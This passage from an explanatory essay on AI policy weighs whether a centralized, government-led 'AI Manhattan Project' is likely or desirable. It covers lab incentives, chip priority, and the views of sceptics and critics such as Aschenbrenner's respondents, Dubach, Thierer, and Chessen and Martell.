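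The labs could avoid this by all refusing to join, since a project without any of them would struggle to find enough experienced researchers. But they compete fiercely, and the first to join would get the most chips. To bring them in, a government might only need to sign a public contract with one large lab and hint that there was room for a second.

### Doubts that a project this large will happen

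Such a hint would have little influence on labs that thought a national project was unlikely. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that electricity was also powerful, spread fast and became essential in war, yet most of its production stayed private. The same is true of steel and computing. But the American government still decided who got steel in 1943, even though most of it was produced privately. Advanced chips would also be easier to control than electricity was, because one foundry makes nearly all of them, though it is in Taiwan.

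The record since 2024 gives the sceptics more support. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of the forecasts, Dubach finds those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected a security response, but commercial deals and looser export controls came instead. The export rule of November 2026 moves back toward the response he expected, but it helps American companies rather than claiming their chips.

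Others oppose a centralized project whether or not it is likely. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against central management or government ownership of AI. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) want a large public program but warn that secret, centralized development would concentrate power in a few hands. They prefer the Apollo program as a model, with public money for technical approaches that companies neglect and for spreading AI through the economy. They do not discuss chip priority, but a program like theirs could instead use it to get accelerators for universities and small companies that Nvidia would otherwise supply last.
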